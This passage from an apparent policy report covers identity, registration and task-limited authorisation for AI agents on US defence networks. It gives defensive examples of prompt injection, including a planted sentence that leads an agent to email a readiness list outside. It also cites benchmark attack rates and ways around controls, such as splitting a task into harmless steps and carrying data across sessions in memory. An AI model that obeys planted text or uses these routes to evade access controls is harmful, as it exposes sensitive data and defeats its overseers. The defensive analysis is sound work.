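| Owner | The supply officer, then whoever takes over her post | Find someone to answer for the agent |
| Purpose | Summarise maintenance reports each morning | Recognise a request that does not fit |
| Model | Vendor, product and version | Find every agent affected when a vendor changes or withdraws a model |
| Tools | Open reports, query parts, send email | See which agents can send or change anything |
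| Data | One report folder, one parts database | Find every agent that read a tampered file |
| Expiry date | Six months after registration | Retire the agent if nobody renews it |

Filling in these records by hand would be slow. At an assumed ten minutes each, records for 100,000 agents would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight people working for a year. A platform that hosts an agent can fill in most fields itself, because it already has a record of the agent's creator, model, and attached files and tools. The creator has to supply the purpose, and the platform can set a default expiry date.

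NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) divides a component's first inventories into users, devices, applications and other categories. An agent belongs partly to all three of those named, since it holds permissions like a user, runs on a machine and consists of software. For the user inventory, a component needs an authoritative source of identities for people and non-person entities, tied to a process that tracks who joins, moves and leaves. The guideline names three such sources for people but none for non-person entities. The steps it then lists deal with people's accounts. The component collects usernames, identifiers and groups from every login system, identifies the privileged accounts and checks the result against logs.

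The device inventory includes non-person entities, and NSA gives internet-connected devices as an example. Each device has an owner, a machine certificate and a patch status, and the network blocks any device not on the list. An agent also needs an owner and a certificate, and its model version is roughly equivalent to patch status. But a component could fill in every user and device field without recording what an agent is for, what instructions it follows or when it should stop.

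NSA leaves each component to define which accounts count as privileged. A sensible definition would include any agent that can change records or send messages outside the unit, even if the person who built it has an ordinary account.

### Unregistered and abandoned agents

Agents built in the GenAI.mil portal are the easiest to find, because the platform can list them. Scripts that call its models through the API are harder to find. An administrator can list the accounts that use the API and look for signs of automation, such as an account that sends 300 prompts an hour or starts at five every morning. Agents that rely on outside commercial models may show up in network traffic. NSA recommends a similar check for ordinary accounts, comparing the user catalogue with system logs and application audit trails to find users missing from the catalogue.

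Agents that run on a person's own laptop are harder to find. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's advice published by @IT, reports that the agency warned in August that such agents often have the full rights of the local user account and are difficult to track in a central register. Their actions look like the user's own, so an administrator has to look for the installed program. Network inspection may miss them too. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky writes that most inspection tools predate the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and may let a malicious connection through. He works for Netskope, a security vendor with an interest in the problem.

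Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity* that blocking every unregistered agent, as NSA does with unlisted devices, can make matters worse. Staff whose useful but unregistered agents stop working may move them to unapproved services, where the organisation has no logs and cannot enforce its rules. *AI Identity* finds no clean solution, because easier registration lets in weaker agents. The trade-off is milder on a platform like GenAI.mil, which can register an agent when someone creates it and reserve the longer forms for agents that can send messages or change data.

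Organisations also tend to overestimate how much they see of their agents' activity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey by Gravitee in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. The survey does not cover the Pentagon specifically, but it is a reason to doubt a component's claim to have a complete register if it has not searched its logs.

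Abandoned agents call for a different test from abandoned user accounts. In NSA's example, a component finds and disables the accounts of former contractors, and an attacker later fails to log in with one contractor's stolen password. A person's account usually goes unused after they leave, but the supply officer's agent would keep running every morning after she moved to another post, so a search for inactive accounts would miss it. An administrator should check whether the owner still holds the post and whether anyone opens the summaries. If those checks miss an abandoned agent, the expiry date still shuts it off.

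The record of a working agent also goes out of date. Kovalsky uses "authority drift" to mean the gradual growth of an agent's access as people connect it to new systems and nobody reviews the total. He cites a theft in August 2025, when attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and took data from more than 700 organisations without having to breach Drift itself. A company that had recorded Drift's tokens and what each gave access to would at least have known what to revoke.

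### From registration to retirement

An agent needs a credential it can present to a database, because a register entry alone does not let the database recognise it. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to running software, and SPIRE is the software that usually implements it. Suppose the supply officer's agent runs as a separate program on a department server that uses both.

1. *Registration.* An administrator enters the agent in the register and tells SPIRE which properties its program must have. These might include the account it runs under, the cloud machine that hosts it and the digest of its software package, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package.
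2. *Attestation.* At five in the morning the program starts and asks for a credential. A SPIRE component on the same machine inspects the program and compares it with the registered properties. Another program on that machine cannot obtain the agent's credential just by asking for it.
3. *Issue.* If the properties match, SPIRE issues a signed certificate or token containing the agent's name. The parts database checks the signature, and the agent checks the database's certificate in return. Neither needs a stored password.
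4. *Renewal.* The credential soon expires, and the agent must obtain another to continue. A well-designed issuer refuses if the agent has passed its expiry date or its software no longer matches.
5. *Retirement.* The administrator deletes the registration, so that SPIRE issues nothing more, and removes the agent's name from the permissions of every system it used. The register entry stays, and no later agent reuses the name, or old logs would point to the wrong program.

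The digest in the second step covers the software package, but a language-model agent's instructions and list of tools often sit in a separate file or database. Someone could rewrite the instructions without changing the digest, and SPIRE would still issue the credential. To prevent this, the platform can also compute a fingerprint of the instructions and tools and make the issuer check it.

Attestation also depends on the machine that performs it, because an attacker who controls the server can falsify the results. Some processors offer a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can give a distant system signed proof of which code is running there. Otsuka and colleagues note that tying a credential to such an area makes a stolen identity harder to copy, though not impossible. They add that the hardware will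 still run an agent that a planted sentence has misled.

### What each kind of identity proves

Some other arrangements need almost no work. If an investigator wants to know how the readiness list reached an outside address, the identity the agent used determines what she can learn from the log.

| Identity | What the log can prove about the email | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own credentials | Someone or something using her account sent it | Almost none at first, but nobody can cut off the agent without cutting off the officer |
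| Shared service account | One of the programs sharing the account sent it | Little at first, but a new key interrupts every program that uses the account |
| Pentagon certificate for a non-person entity | The holder of an enrolled machine's or service's private key sent it | Enrolment, renewal and an owner for each certificate |
| Workload identity such as SPIFFE | A program with registered properties, on a known machine, sent it | An issuing service, and inspection software on every machine |
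| Decentralised identifier | The holder of a key that a named issuer vouched for sent it | Digital wallets, registries and revocation lists that other systems must be able to read |

Letting the agent use the officer's own credentials leaves the worst evidence. A security executive argues in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that the log would show her account but not whether she sent the email, the agent sent it for her, or the agent took a route nobody expected. NIST makes the same objection and, according to @IT, is concerned that the confusion becomes a legal problem in areas such as payments and medical records. An officer under investigation could blame the agent for something she did herself, and investigators could not use the log to disprove it.

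A shared account separates programs from people, but if 40 agents use it, an investigator can't tell from the account which of them acted. The keys to such accounts also tend to last a long time and turn up unencrypted in settings files and logs, where an attacker can copy them. In the Gravitee survey, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

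An advantage of the Pentagon's certificates is that the department already runs the authority that issues them. NSA's guideline extends that authority from people to devices, and its example includes infrastructure equipment. But a server's certificate identifies only the server, so if 500 agents run there, an investigator still has to work out which one acted. The department could issue a certificate to each agent, but it would then have to enrol and renew them as fast as staff create agents.

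SPIFFE automates that work, and Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses it in production together with related standards. It is less suited to agents that staff build in a portal. Such an agent may be only a saved set of instructions that a vendor's service loads when needed, and the same service may run thousands of other agents. SPIFFE would then identify the service but not the agent, so the investigator would have to rely on the vendor's record of which agent was active.

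Decentralised identifiers let an agent carry signed credentials that another organisation can check without contacting a central identity provider. That could help when an agent works with an allied force whose systems have no connection to the Pentagon's. The benefit is small within the department, which already has a central authority. Otsuka and colleagues find that these schemes still need central bodies to run registries and revoke credentials.

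The best choice for an agent that runs as its own program and stays on department networks is a workload identity backed by the department's certificate authority, with the agent's register number in the identity's name. Portal agents need their register number in every entry the platform logs. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the running costs are hard to predict because researchers have not yet measured them for large numbers of agents. Even with the best of these identities, the investigator could identify only which agent sent the email and would not learn why it did so.

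### When a changed agent is still the same agent

Agents change more often than people or laptops do, because vendors update the model, owners rewrite the instructions, and someone adds a tool. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether organisations should tie it to hardware, software or their own boundaries.

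One approach is to end an agent's identity whenever its model changes. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) does this by including a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identifier, so modifying the model invalidates the identifier. Nobody can then swap the model unnoticed. But if a hypothetical 60,000 agents used the same model, one vendor update would invalidate all their identifiers on the same day. An investigator would also find a single agent's history scattered across many identifiers.

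The opposite approach is to give an agent a permanent name that stays the same however the agent changes. This keeps its history together but hides the changes. The supply officer's agent could gain the ability to delete records and still look like the agent her commander approved.

A register can avoid both problems by giving each agent a permanent number and a separate version identifier for its current make-up. The number stays tied to the agent's purpose and to whoever is responsible for it. The version identifier is a fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tools and connected data sources. Each run also gets its own label, because many copies of an agent may run at once and an investigator needs to know which one acted. The agent's credential carries the number, the version identifier and the run label.

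That arrangement gives a workable answer in most cases. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions creates a new version that needs no review. A new model or tool also creates a new version, but the old approval should not carry over automatically. If the officer hands the agent to her successor, it keeps its number once the successor accepts responsibility. If she turns it into an agent that orders parts, it has a new purpose and needs a new number. A colleague's copy also gets a new number, with a note of the original, so that anyone who finds a flaw in one can check the other. The fingerprint excludes memory, which may change with every session, but the platform should log what enters memory.

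The model is the weak point because the department cannot compute a fingerprint of a commercial model whose parameters it does not hold. The register has to rely on the vendor's version name, so if the vendor changes the model and keeps the name, the fingerprint stays the same. Model cards, the published descriptions of models, don't help because they offer no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one described. Researchers have proposed ways to identify which model produced an answer from the model's internal calculations, but until vendors offer something similar, the department needs contracts that require vendors to report every change to a model.

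### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, received more than 600 responses. NIST used those responses in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post published on its security blog on 27 August 2026. NIST described many of the difficulties with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades" and pointed implementers to existing standards, including SPIFFE, and to short-lived credentials for short-lived agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse.

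NIST's most detailed statement so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out ten tenets. Booth (2026) published it on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it serves and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal and temporary, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. A shared account or borrowed login would not meet the requirement for a distinct identity.

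NIST's view that agents mostly raise old problems is disputed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) agrees with NIST that organisations can extend their existing identity systems, provided that each agent has its own identity and lifecycle. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* calls traditional systems "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of interacting agents, and Otsuka and colleagues want agent identity designed from first principles. The strongest evidence for redesign concerns agents that pass work to other agents across several organisations, where no production standard can trace the last action back to the person who authorised the first. The supply officer's agent, however, works alone inside one department, and existing standards can give it a name, a credential and an owner. The unsolved problems are therefore no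 reason to leave it on a shared account.

NIST's work is unfinished, and it concedes that current standards and products do not yet meet every tenet. In September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agents in software development. GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI’s Role in DevSecOps* describes researchers there studying how to trace an agent's actions to accountable people. The project will produce a practice guide with example designs and build details. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The page gives no publication date for the guide, so components working towards September 2027 cannot count on having it in time.

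### The intelligence agencies' birth certificate

Cossa said in August that the identity system his office planned to test would become one of the intelligence community's newest "services of common concern", which one office provides for all the agencies. Breaking Defense wrote that people, devices and AI agents need a digital birth certificate.

The comparison fits registration well. A birth certificate records where someone came from and who is responsible for them, and other authorities rely on it to issue their own documents. It does not prove that the holder is the person named, which is why agents also need attestation. It also stays the same for life, while an agent's model and tools may change within a month. A service that issued only birth certificates would cover an agent's permanent number in the register but not its version, and it would need an equivalent of a death certificate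 for retired agents. In public remarks, Cossa did not say how the service would handle new versions or retired agents.

### DISA's replacement for the Pentagon's identity system

The Pentagon's chief information officer assigned DISA to provide an enterprise ICAM system, up to the secret level, by September 2027. On 6 November 2026, DISA invited companies to propose a prototype for the next version, to run in the cloud at IL5 and IL6. In the solicitation, Mitchell reports, DISA calls ICAM "the critical first layer" of the department's zero-trust architecture and admits to serious faults in the present system. DISA describes them as problems with the whole system, but each would cause particular trouble for agents.

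The first fault is that identities are split across several directories. If the supply officer is listed in one directory and her agent in another, the system that should stop the agent may not receive notice when she leaves. An administrator could also delete the agent from one directory while it still has a working account elsewhere. Counts become unreliable too, because an agent may have several entries under different names or none at all.

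FedHub, which lets people use systems outside their own military service, has what DISA calls "severe latency". DISA has published no figure, but if each check took two seconds, the officer would hardly notice one delay in a morning. An agent that opened 40 reports in another service's system would wait 80 seconds, and one that made 5,000 queries would wait almost three hours. Engineers would then be tempted to check once and reuse the answer, the same shortcut that let an attacker in through the customer support agent the Five Eyes agencies described.

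The present system's old authorisation models also prevent what DISA calls dynamic evaluation of identity attributes, so the system cannot take account of changing facts about whoever requests access. Relevant facts about a person, such as rank or posting, may stay the same for months, but an agent's version or attestation result can change between runs. Even a perfect attestation service would achieve little if the system that grants access could not use its results.

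The last fault concerns separation of roles, the rule that the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. DISA says that current workflows violate the department's requirements for financial controls and threaten its supply chain's integrity. Agents create a new way around the rule, because one officer could own both the agent that orders parts and the agent that approves the orders. A system that compared only the two agents' accounts would find separate identities and allow the payment. To enforce the rule, it would have to look up each agent's owner.

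The passages Mitchell quotes from the solicitation mention users but not AI agents. The detailed requirements, which DISA restricts access to, may include agents. Companies had until 30 November to submit proposals, which leaves about ten months to choose a supplier, build the prototype and, without unscheduled downtime, move a system that the whole department depends on. Components that give agents identities before then will probably have to move those identities to the new system. They can make that easier by keeping each agent's register number independent of any one directory, so that the agent's history and its owner's name survive the move.

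## Deciding what an agent may do, request by request

Once a system has identified the agent making a request, it must decide what that agent may do, which is called authorisation. When the supply officer's agent requests a table from the parts database, the database can confirm the agent's name from its credential. The policy engine then needs a rule for whether the agent may read that table for that officer as part of its current job.

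### Roles and attributes

Most access rules for people are based on roles. Under *role-based* access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "supply officer", gives people the role and takes it away when they leave the post. Roles are easy to review, because a commander can read a list of 20 and see who can do what. They are much less suited to work done on someone else's behalf. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a role cannot express the rule that an agent may open a dataset only for a particular user and within a particular job. An administrator could create a role for every combination, but an assumed 50 officers, ten agents and four tasks would require 2,000 roles.

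In *attribute-based* access control, the policy engine gathers facts about a request when it arrives and allows the request only if those facts meet every condition. The table lists seven inputs to the decision on the parts table, with invented values.

| Input | Value in this request | A value that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Supply officer, still in her post | An officer who has moved to another unit |
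| Agent | Registered, running its approved version | A version with a new tool that nobody has reviewed |
| Task | Morning maintenance summary | A staffing report |
| Resource | Parts table | Readiness list |
| Data label | Controlled unclassified, logistics | Controlled unclassified, medical |
| Device | Department server that passed attestation | A server with an overdue patch |
| Time | 5.00, during the daily run | Noon, when no run is due |

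One such rule can cover all 50 officers, because it refers to whoever owns the run rather than a named person. It is harder to audit than a role, because an administrator has to test the rule against every table to find everything the agent can open. It also depends on accurate inputs, so a medical file mislabeled as logistics would get through.

Tallam also objects that attribute rules are applied to each request separately, so they cannot limit what an agent assembles from several permitted requests. *Relationship-based* control is a closer fit, in Tallam's view. It derives permissions from recorded links, such as an officer's link to her unit and the unit's link to its vehicles. However, existing versions treat these links as lasting, while an agent's authority should end with the job. An attribute rule can draw on both role-based and relationship-based control by using the officer's role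 and her link to the unit as inputs.

The rule also has to cover missing inputs. Tallam describes a company's AI platform whose gateway failed to tie a user's session to one workspace and fell back to a general login, so the user's later requests reached material outside the workspace. No attacker was involved, and the engineers fixed the problem by making such requests fail. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) uses the same default in its formal model, where the policy engine refuses a request if a required fact about the agent's security is missing, stale or unverifiable. The default is sound, but applying it to data labels would block a lot of legitimate work in a department that is still tagging its files.

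### The intersection rule

An agent's rights on a given run should be the overlap of three lists: what its user may do, what the department has approved the agent to do, and what the task needs. In the notation of sets,

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's approval ∩ task's needs.

Suppose the supply officer may read 12 repositories, and her agent is approved for five of them because she also uses it for a weekly fuel report. The morning summary needs two of those five, the report folder and the parts database, so the agent gets access to only those two for that task. If the agent used her login instead, it would have access to all 12, and an instruction planted in something it read could send it to any of them.

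The agent can end up with less access than even the shortest list allows. If one of its five repositories belongs to another battalion and the officer is not allowed to read it, the agent can read at most four on her behalf. If the morning summary needs that repository, the agent can read only one of the summary's two sources. The platform should then show her what is missing, since a commander could mistake a partial summary for a complete one.

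Restricting access by repository is also too coarse for this example. The readiness list is in the parts database, so an agent limited to the right two repositories could still read it. The task's permissions have to specify tables and actions. If they allow the agent only to read the report folder, read the parts table, and send one message to the commander, the query for the readiness list fails, and so does the email to the outside address.

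In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) gives a fuller version of the rule. When two sets of limits apply, an agent may use only the resources, actions and data classes that both permit, and it may not carry out any combination of actions that either forbids. For example, a data owner could forbid reading a sensitive record and sending a message outside the department in the same session. An agent with permission for each action could then do only one of them per session. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats hard limits the same way, so one party's prohibition is enough to rule out an action.

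Two of the three lists should already exist, the user's in the identity system and the agent's in the register, but somebody has to write the task's list. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people must set such limits in advance, not the agent at run time. If the supply officer's agent chose its own limits after reading the planted sentence, it could give itself access to the readiness list.

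### Whether an agent should inherit its user's access

The simplest alternative is to let the agent inherit its user's permissions. Nobody has to maintain a second set, and the agent cannot show the officer anything she could not have opened herself. This also suits open-ended work, because the agent can consult any source she can.

She has access to 12 repositories because her job has many parts, and the department relies on her training and judgement not to misuse it. The argument against letting her agent inherit all of that access is that the agent has only one job and may obey text written by a stranger. Tallam rejects full inheritance as a breach of least privilege, but also notes that an agent limited to its own service identity may lack the access to finish its work.

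Giving an agent broad rights of its own creates another version of the confused deputy problem. Suppose a maintenance agent serves a whole battalion and may read every company's readiness data. A private who may see only his own company's vehicles asks it to compare all the companies. The agent's rights cover the request, so a policy engine that checks only those rights releases the data. Under the intersection rule, the engine would also check the private's rights and release only his own company's data.

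Checking the user's rights does not stop the planted sentence, though, because the query it triggers for the readiness list runs in the officer's name. Only the agent's approval or the task's list can exclude that query.

Tallam holds that the user's authorisation should be necessary but not sufficient. This is the right default for an agent acting for one person, but it is too strict for some useful work. For example, a staff officer may be entitled to know what share of a brigade's vehicles is ready but not to see each unit's records. An agent limited to the officer's rights could not calculate the figure. The data owner could instead approve a separate service that reads the records and returns only the percentage. The officer's agent would need permission to call that service and would never hold the records.

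### A delegation token, field by field

Once the policy engine has worked out the overlap, the systems that receive the agent's requests need a reliable record of it. A *delegation token* is a short signed statement of what one party allows another to do. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. A token for the morning summary might look like this, again with invented entries.

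| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The agent's register number, version and run label | Ties the token to one run |
| For whom | The supply officer | Allows a check of her rights and puts her name in the log |
| Purpose | Morning maintenance summary | Points to the task's list |
| Permitted actions | Read the report folder and the parts table; send one message to the commander | Sets the outer limit on every request |
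| Forbidden combinations | Reading a sensitive record and writing to an outside address | Blocks harmful pairs of permitted actions |
| Further delegation | Two more agents at most | Stops the chain from growing |
| Until when | 5.30, or 100 requests | Ends the permission if nobody withdraws it |
| Serial number and signature | A unique number, signed by the issuer | Exposes copies and alterations |

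*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes group delegation, which takes effect only when several people approve. A unit could use it to require two signatures before an agent orders an engine.

At five o'clock the issuing service looks up the three lists, computes their overlap and signs the token. The agent presents the token and its own credential. An enforcement point checks the signature, confirms that the credential belongs to the agent named in the token's first field, and compares the request with the limits. The language model takes no part in these checks, so a planted sentence cannot override them.

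The comparison with the credential matters because anyone who holds an ordinary *bearer* token can use it, while a thief who copies a bound token also needs the agent's private key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a stricter arrangement in which a custodian keeps the credentials and carries out each approved operation, so the agent has no reusable credential to leak.

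The purpose field is the weakest part of the token because a database cannot determine whether a query serves a "morning maintenance summary". Muruaga therefore pairs the written purpose with lists that software can check a request against. These lists cover the resources and actions that fit the purpose, and the resources that remain off limits whatever else the token allows.

Much of this can build on OAuth, the web standard that lets an application act for a user without holding the user's password. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange can already record a chain of parties acting for one another. But according to Muruaga, it does not require the infrastructure to narrow permissions at each step, forbid combinations of actions, or consider what the agent has already done.

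A token also shows only that someone granted a permission, not that a particular request met the policy in force. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that each request carry proof that it did. Its model ties together the agent, the action, the resource, the circumstances, the policy version, a single-use number and the time. The agent supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An allied force's database could then confirm that a request met an agreed policy without receiving data on the officer's clearance.

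The prototype took about 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to check it, averaged over 20 runs that included the time to start the software. It covers a whole plan at once and leaves out the circumstances of the request. A valid proof does not show that the software then executed the same request. Showing that would require trusted evidence from the machine that runs the software. The proof would add little inside the department, where the policy engine can look up the officer's attributes directly.

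### Authority along a chain of agents

If the officer's agent hands its parts queries to a parts agent, which then asks a warehouse agent about stock, the intersection rule should apply again at each handover.

1. The officer's agent may read the report folder and the parts table, and may send one message. It passes on only the right to read the parts table.
2. The parts agent also has approval to fill in order forms. Nobody passed it that right for this job, so here it can only read the table.
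3. The parts agent needs stock levels for 20 parts. It passes on the right to read those 20 rows, and an attacker who controls the warehouse agent gets no more than that.

Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach cannot increase from one step to the next, provided the infrastructure does the narrowing and the whole chain shares one budget. With a shared budget, the token's 100 requests would be the total for all three agents. The proof doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks. If every agent passes on everything it received, each new agent adds another place to attack without reducing the potential damage.

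In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They considered four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that seeks wider permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They examined the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents, running LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three stopped any of the attacks. MCP's authorisation rules, which they assessed from the specification, gave partial protection against stolen tokens. A unit that builds agents with these toolkits therefore has to add the limits itself.

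The two researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools and issues a narrower, bound token at each handover. It blocked all four attacks and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, each with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 with an unrestricted bearer token.

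The size of that difference depends on the set-up, because the researchers chose both the number of actions and a baseline with no limits. The more useful result is that the damage depended on the sub-agent's task and did not grow with the size of the network. However, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the method can be no more secure than the attestation it relies on.

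A chain of tokens can also leave an investigator without enough evidence. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that when an agent signs a claim about who gave it a job, the signature does not show that the named party agreed. An attacker with the warehouse agent's key could sign a false claim that the job came from the officer's agent. The delegating agent should therefore sign each handover too.

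Conditions can also change after agents delegate authority. Khan and Syed distinguish the authority an agent has received from the part it may use now, which can shrink but never exceed what it received. In their example, agent A delegates to B and B to C, and C may read and write a resource. If a monitor then reports a problem with A, and the policy makes A's condition relevant only to writing, C can still read but can no longer write, although its token has not changed. A problem with C can also affect B. If C takes in hostile text, the policy can restrict that branch of the work and have B's part in it reassessed, while unrelated branches continue. The model depends on another system to detect the problem and on repeated checks, which a later section covers.

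### Prototypes and working systems

Muruaga ran the largest tests of these ideas. One checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool call in InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents. They blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Another inserted the attacker's call straight after the agent's first legitimate one in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With the rules in place, the success rate of attacks that sent data out fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. For attacks that deleted things, it fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.

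Inserting the call directly makes the test stricter because the model has no chance to resist. But the test is also lenient, since the attacker acts only once, at a fixed point, and does not adjust to refusals. Muruaga added 23 adaptive attacks, but designed them personally. The result for data theft also depends on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded.

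The six main proposals differ in how much evidence stands behind them.

| Proposal | What it offers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Extensions to existing login standards | Worked examples, such as booking a holiday |
| Muruaga | Prototype that limits actions and their combinations | Public benchmarks with simulated tasks |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | Prototype broker for chains of agents | Simulated attacks with no live model |
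| Tallam | Seven requirements, with no design of its own | Failures on a company's working platform |
| Khan and Syed | Formal model | Worked cases, with no implementation |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Prototype of a proof for each plan | 20 timed runs |

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that they say follows the same principles. Their measurements come from the separate broker, so they don't show how well the product works.

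Evidence from deployed systems is thinner and less encouraging. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Tallam cites a healthcare organisation that ran nine agents under zero-trust controls for 90 days, where automated security tests still produced four high-severity findings. Neither case involved a military network, but both suggest that a component should test its own configuration before relying on results from a prototype.

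### Temporary permissions for every task

A permission that exists only for one task gives an attacker less time to use it, and no access remains after the agent is retired. Issuing and checking these permissions takes little computing time. The broker needed about 5.4 microseconds to exchange a token on a laptop, so 100,000 tokens, one for each agent in April's official count, would take roughly half a second. Muruaga's fuller check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Both figures exclude network delays, which the slow links between the military services' identity systems would add.

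Writing the task lists is much harder to scale. If each of 100,000 agents had three tasks and an official needed five minutes to review each task's list, the reviews would take 25,000 hours. If standard templates for jobs like travel forms and meeting summaries covered nine tasks in ten, the remaining reviews would take 2,500 hours. Muruaga's tests give some support for using templates. The office tasks involved 32 tools, but seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences were enough to cover the harmful outcomes Muruaga had identified.

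Tight permissions also stop some legitimate work. Without them, the agents completed 96.2% of the office tasks in the AgentDojo test. With them, the agents completed 86.7% when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions, and 81.5% when nobody could. On a platform with thousands of agents, staff would notice that loss every day and might press for wider permissions. Reviewers may also start approving requests without reading them.

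An agent's permission is better limited by number of requests than by time. Suppose an agent makes ten requests a second and loses its authorisation just after receiving a 30-minute token. If nothing rechecks the token, the agent can make 18,000 more requests. A limit of 100 requests would cap that number at 100, however fast the agent works. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which limiting permissions by operation count reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

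The shortest permission covers a single act. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent against the same record of authority as the organisation's human delegates, sets aside part of any overall limit, and then issues a single-use credential. If an officer may spend $10,000 and two of her agents each try to order $6,000 of parts at the same moment, only one order can go through. The extra step is worthwhile for purchases but would be excessive for opening 40 reports.

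Temporary permissions look workable for repetitive jobs, where one reviewed list can serve thousands of runs. The case for using them everywhere is weaker, because each unusual task needs a new list and the person requesting the work will rarely want to wait for it.

### Where the rule fails

Even with a perfect intersection of permissions, the agent can still misuse those that remain. In Muruaga's InjecAgent test, 60.4% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm rather than data theft still succeeded. Each needed only one action, which the session's permissions allowed. Muruaga treats such attacks as out of scope because stopping them requires examining the details of each action. A planted sentence that falsifies the commander's summary is one such attack.

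Finer categories of action help somewhat. Of the 18 attacks that got through in the AgentDojo test, 12 created false calendar entries. The rules classed these as ordinary writing, which the user's real task also required. A separate permission for calendar entries would have blocked them when the task was to edit a document, but not when it was to arrange a meeting.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that are each harmless on their own. Tallam cites a study in which this method succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. Muruaga's forbidden combinations address part of the problem, but the record of past actions covers only one session. An agent with memory could read and store the readiness list on Monday, then send it out on Tuesday, and neither session would contain the forbidden pair.

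The rule also fails when nobody can say what the task needs, as with the earlier question of why readiness has fallen since the spring. South and colleagues propose turning plain-language permissions into auditable access rules. Software can produce such rules, with some loss of protection. Muruaga reports that Progent, another system for limiting agents, let through 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks when it generated its policies automatically and none when people wrote them.

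Vague requests are harder than those benchmark tasks, which are fairly specific. Tallam cites a test in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, missed 81.0% of the cases it should have caught. The testers had deliberately made the limits of the agent's authority ambiguous. That rate would overestimate misses in everyday use, where most requests are clearer, but an investigation into falling readiness starts with that kind of ambiguity.

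The officer could split the investigation into two runs. In the first, the agent would see only a catalogue of repositories and propose which ones to open, with a reason for each. She would strike out any that looked irrelevant, and the agent would receive a token for the rest in the second run. If the evidence then pointed to a contractor's invoices that were not on her list, the agent would have to stop and ask again.

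## Controlling the data, tools and networks an agent can reach

A delegation token limits an agent only if an enforcement point that handles its requests checks the token and can refuse them. An agent platform has five natural places for an enforcement point. The table shows what happens at each one on the morning of the attack with the supply officer's original agent, which is allowed to query the whole parts database and email anyone.

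| Between | What an enforcement point there can check | Effect on the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| User and platform | The officer's identity, her laptop and anything she uploads | None, because the sentence arrives in a report that the agent opens later |
| Model and tools | The name and details of each tool call | Stops the theft if the rules cover tables and recipients as well as tools |
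| Agent and data | The agent's right to each table or record | Stops the query for the readiness list |
| Agent and agent | What one agent asks of another, and on whose authority | None here, because the agent works alone |
| Platform and internet | The destination and contents of whatever leaves | Stops the email to the outside address |

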